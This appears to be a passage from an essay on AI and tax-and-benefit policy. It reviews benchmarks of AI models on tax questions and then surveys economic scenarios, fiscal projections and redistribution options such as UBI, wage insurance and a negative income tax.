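Ghenis also thinks AI assistants will need reliable calculators for questions about taxes and benefits. Tax rules change every year and differ between states, and a family's benefits can depend on dozens of facts. In *Cosilico*, a chapter of Society in Silico, he argues that an assistant should send those facts to software that always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and then explain the result.

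Ghenis's main evidence is out of date. In a 2023 study, GPT-4 answered 186 of 276 true-or-false tax questions correctly, or 67 percent. Society in Silico wrongly calls this "worse than a coin flip", because a coin flip would get about half right. The study gave GPT-4 the text of the tax code, and GPT-4's mistakes came from misreading the law, not from arithmetic.

More recent tests support his concern better. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) found that the best AI models correctly completed fewer than a third of its simplified federal tax returns. *PolicyBench v2* (Ghenis, 2026) tested models in February on 14 outputs, including food assistance and state income tax, for 100 invented households. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 10 percent of the reference answer 72.3 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 70.8 percent, and GPT-5.2 62.1 percent. With access to PolicyEngine, the three models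 that completed both parts of the test scored 100 percent.

That perfect score showed only that the models could call the calculator, not that they could gather the right facts from a real person or explain the result correctly. The test scored the calculator's output instead of the model's reply, and filled in the household's details if the model left them out. The reference answers also came from PolicyEngine itself, which describes them on its *PolicyBench* page as "not administrative truth". The current public version tests only models without tools.

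AI systems have improved since then, and many can now look up the law and write their own code. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.64 percent on Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, which gives AI agents research questions about US corporate tax. The best score on its calculation questions was about 88 percent. These questions are different from those a family would ask, and often harder, but the scores suggest that an agent can do much of the work without a purpose-built calculator. A shared calculator still has an advantage for policy, because people can check it once and then use the same rules for millions of households.

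Ghenis hopes to sell that service through Cosilico. He plans to combine coded rules, about 100 million artificial households and tools for testing reforms. In late 2024 he said the company had no paying customers and was more of a thesis than a product. By April 2026 Civic Tech Field Guide's *Cosilico* entry listed it as an active for-profit business that runs open-source software for clients. Because Ghenis would be selling the calculator, PolicyBench is weaker evidence that AI models need one than tests with independently checked answers.

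## How much redistribution an AI economy would need

Employment data can't yet show how large an AI shock a household model should assume. US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, and Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, put it at 4.1 percent in November. Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with its AI model, Claude.

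Most signs of harm concern people at the start of their careers. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in June that employment had grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. McCrory's comparison could miss part of this, because a graduate who never gets a first job doesn't belong to any occupation. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, likewise saw difficult problems in "certain pockets of the labor market".

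Wages may also change before employment does, as Imas expects. He directs research at Google DeepMind on the economics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, and finds the wider economy almost unchanged so far. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked five groups, including academic economists and employees of AI companies, what would happen by 2030. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI but economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year.

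### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, gives figures for 2030 under three sets of assumptions about AI, labelled modest, substantial and extreme. It includes no estimate of how likely each scenario is.

Their model treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. AI can do a task alone or help a worker do it. It directly affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers and include management, professional, sales and office jobs. When AI takes over some of their tasks, firms need fewer of these workers, their wages fall behind, and some have to look for other kinds of work. The search takes time, so unemployment rises. Firms also need more computers and other capital, which raises owners' income.

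In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks by 2030 and firms use it 60 percent of the time, so it affects 30 percent of the work in the economy. It does 90 percent of that work without a human and creates no new tasks for people. In the modest scenario, AI affects 4 percent of the work, does half of that without a human, and creates one new task for people for every two it automates.

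| 2030, compared with no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy (GDP) | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total pay in cognitive occupations | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

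Total labor income rises slightly in all three scenarios. In the extreme one, workers get 45.2 percent of an economy that is 1.324 times as large, about the same amount as 60 percent of the original. But there are about a fifth fewer cognitive jobs than in mid-2026, and wages in them are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI. Wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher because labor there has become scarce. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' lost income would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost together. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off, on average, than without AI.

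This result depends on how easily the economy can add capital, which nobody has measured well for AI. If data centers and machines are slow to build, their owners can charge more for them. In that case, the extreme scenario's GDP gain shrinks to 21.3 percent and the labor share drops to 41.2 percent, so workers as a group earn about 17 percent less than they would without AI. If firms could always add capital at its usual cost, workers would earn about 17 percent more.

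Labor income also falls in a variant that combines the substantial scenario's progress in AI with the extreme scenario's job disruption and a limited supply of capital. GDP is 7.2 percent higher, but workers lose an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP, or roughly 7 percent of their pay. Compensating cognitive workers would use 84 percent of the economy's gain. AI that replaces many people without being very productive could be harder to deal with than the extreme scenario, because there would be less new income to share.

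A household model would need more detail than these scenarios provide. Anthropic's model assumes that everyone in the same group of occupations earns the same wage, and it doesn't identify which workers own capital. It also leaves open whether many workers take pay cuts or a smaller number lose their jobs. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjust freely, cognitive workers' pay falls by 42 percent and only 2.6 percent of them are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, their pay ends up 2.8 percent higher, but 24 percent are unemployed. PolicyEngine's poverty estimates could differ greatly between these two cases, even with the same tax and benefit rules.

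### Why growth matters

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the labor share alone is a poor guide to how much redistribution AI will require. In his post on Marginal Revolution, a blog he co-writes, he calculates how far the share could fall before workers as a group earned less than they would have without AI:

break-even labor share = 60% × (GDP without AI ÷ GDP with AI).

He assumes that the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, the labor share can fall to about 45 percent after ten years without any loss of total labor income. With growth of 10 percent, it can fall to 28 percent.

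When growth is slow, even a small fall in the labor share can leave workers needing a large transfer. In Tabarrok's pessimistic case, the economy grows by 2.1 percent a year, the share falls to 56.6 percent, and workers need a transfer of 2.7 percent of GDP to make up the loss. In his fastest case, the share falls to 22.9 percent, but because the economy grows by 10 percent a year, the transfer needed is only 5.3 percent of GDP.

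In the earlier three-household example, AI moved income from workers to owners while the total stayed at $300,000. Suppose instead that labor income stays at $200,000 and capital income doubles from $100,000 to $200,000. The labor share falls from two-thirds to one-half, but no one's pay falls. At the same tax rates of 25 percent on labor income and 15 percent on capital income, revenue rises from $65,000 to $80,000. The government could give each household $5,000 without raising tax rates, which would increase household A's net income by a third. Inequality would still be higher than before AI, with a Gini coefficient of 0.47 instead of 0.44.

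These totals can also stay the same when one household loses all its pay. If A loses its $20,000 and C's pay rises by the same amount, total labor income, the labor share and tax revenue are the same as in the previous case, but A is left with nothing.

| Net income, thousands of dollars | Household A | Household B | Household C | Kept by government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 15 | 49.25 | 170.75 | 65 |
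| Capital income doubles | 15 | 53.5 | 251.5 | 80 |
| Capital income doubles, and A's pay goes to C | 0 | 53.5 | 266.5 | 80 |
| Same, with a 30% capital tax and $15,000 for each household | 15 | 67 | 253 | 65 |

The extra $15,000 in revenue would exactly restore A's original income if the government sent all of it to A. An equal split would give A only $5,000. To give every household $15,000, the government would have to double the capital tax rate to 30 percent. B and C would still have much more than before AI, as long as the higher tax didn't shrink capital income too much.

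In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) accepts that totals hide losses but thinks Anthropic's paper overstates how hard those losses are to fix. He argues that over ten years, much of the adjustment would happen as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead. He ran Anthropic's model over ten years and found that only the modest scenario would require a net transfer to workers as a group. But Korinek and colleagues stopped at 2030 largely because their model leaves out advances in robotics. Over a longer period, robots might compete for the physical jobs that displaced workers take in the model.

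Tabarrok would also compensate workers by replacing taxes on pay with taxes on consumption. If workers account for 45 percent of consumption, each dollar of tax moved from pay to consumption saves them 55 cents. Moving taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would save them 2.75 percent of GDP. The saving would be smaller if workers spend more of their income than owners do. Cutting taxes on pay also wouldn't help the unemployed, and Tabarrok agrees that they would need payments.

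### What AI could do to the federal budget

Growth would also help the government's finances, though perhaps by less than official projections suggest. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) started from a Congressional Budget Office projection that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 30 years. They estimated the effect of four AI scenarios, assuming no major policy changes.

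In the mildest scenario, AI raises annual productivity growth by half a percentage point and everyone's income rises in proportion. Debt after 30 years is lower than projected by 39 percent of GDP. If the richest fifth receive all the gains instead, the reduction is 49 percent of GDP, because they pay higher tax rates. A third scenario adds job losses, with unemployment and the share of adults outside the labor force each about one percentage point higher. The effect on debt is roughly the same, because the economists assume that the remaining workers make up for the lost labor.

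In their most disruptive scenario, productivity growth rises by one percentage point. Unemployment rises by two percentage points, the share of adults in the labor force falls by four points, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth. Debt is again lower by 49 percent of GDP, even though the economy grows much faster, because the economists assume this capital income is taxed at only 15 percent. If the same people earned the extra income partly from work, the tax rate would be 25.9 percent and debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP.

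Most of the improvement comes from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, such as Social Security, which raises existing retirees' pensions in line with prices, not wages. In the mildest scenario, such spending accounts for 30 of the 39 percentage points, and extra tax revenue for only two. Dynan and colleagues point out that Congress has usually kept much of its spending roughly stable relative to GDP. If it did so again, part of the apparent saving would disappear, leaving less room for new cash payments.

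Dynan and colleagues list UBI as a possible response only in the most disruptive scenario. They estimate that $15,000 a year for everyone would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending other than defense and interest. Ghenis's case for paying everyone is based on poverty and on the people targeted programs miss. The AI scenarios add little to it. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, a UBI would go to electricians whose wages had risen by a third as well as to accountants who had lost their jobs.

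Dynan and colleagues look for policies that would be useful in several scenarios, since nobody knows which one is coming. One is a small, modernized version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that helped people who lost jobs because of imports. It offered training, longer unemployment benefits and, for workers aged 50 and over, wage insurance that covered half the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years. Another is a public fund that would start buying modest amounts of company shares. Congress could make either policy start automatically if unemployment or the capital share passed a set level. The economists think the costs might not be large, but they didn't estimate them.

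### Doubts about the premise

Some critics think governments are preparing for a problem that may never arise. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, calculates that the labor share would have to drop from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year to reduce tax revenue. For revenue to stay below its starting level, the share would have to keep falling, to about 21 percent by the tenth year. From the 1950s to 2023, the share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent. ITIF expects displaced workers to find new occupations and warns that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment in AI.

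The historical record gives good reason to doubt that the labor share will collapse, but ITIF's test of the tax base is too easy to pass. The test checks only whether revenue would fall below its starting dollar amount, and the growth rate it uses, roughly 4 percent a year, appears to include inflation. After ten years of inflation, the same dollar revenue would pay for much less. Korinek and Lockwood worry that the tax base will shrink just when more people need help. But ITIF's model also leaves out the extra tax that owners would pay on their higher incomes, so it overstates the loss of revenue.

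Bourne (2026), an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a similar objection to UBI itself in *Debatable*. He says $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half the federal budget, and he sees little point in debating such a program before mass job losses appear. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a paper from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty is no excuse for not helping workers now. Experience with Chinese imports supports preparing early, because much of the policy debate began only after the damage to workers and towns was entrenched. But this history is a better argument for programs that can expand quickly than for starting a full UBI today.

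### Jobs, insurance or cash

Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, wants full employment to be the main goal. He argues that UBI and similar plans undervalue the purpose and social contact people get from work, and that their cost would crowd out efforts to create jobs. He also thinks workers need full employment to bargain for a share of AI's gains. He would create jobs in fields like care, and points to the New Deal's Civilian Conservation Corps, whose participants lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives.

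Some survey evidence supports him. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey in which 67 percent of Americans thought a world without traditional jobs would be mostly bad. Asked how people should get an income in such a world, 39 percent chose guaranteed public jobs and 31 percent chose a UBI. The best reply is that cash can reach people sooner and can also help those too ill to work. Public jobs would have to be useful, quick to learn and unlikely to replace private ones. Care for older people might qualify, but construction now needs far more skilled labor than in the 1930s.

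Another approach is to expand existing welfare programs, starting with unemployment insurance. Workers don't have to prove that AI cost them their jobs to collect it. But it typically replaces only about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Someone who has to learn a new occupation may need longer, and someone who takes a worse job gets nothing further. Congress could pay higher benefits for longer, but this would reduce the pressure to find work, which matters less if there are too few jobs.

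Economists at Google DeepMind have compared a wider range of options. Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluated 11 policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*. A DeepMind research paper with the same title used an automated multi-agent method to assess 24 policies, in conditions ranging from mild job disruption to an economy that hardly needs human labor. It recommends a negative income tax as the foundation of a "least regret" strategy, supported by targeted industrial policy. Such ratings can help narrow the options, but they can't replace estimates of how a specific plan would affect households.

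A negative income tax would respond automatically when people lost pay. Under the $10,000 version described earlier, a worker whose earnings fell from $20,000 to $4,000 would receive $8,000, whether or not AI caused the drop. But an accountant who went from an $80,000 job to a $30,000 one would receive nothing, because the payment stops at $20,000 of earnings. Wage insurance at the old program's rate would pay her $25,000 a year, before any cap, but would give nothing to someone who couldn't find a new job. A government that wanted to help both would need more than one program.
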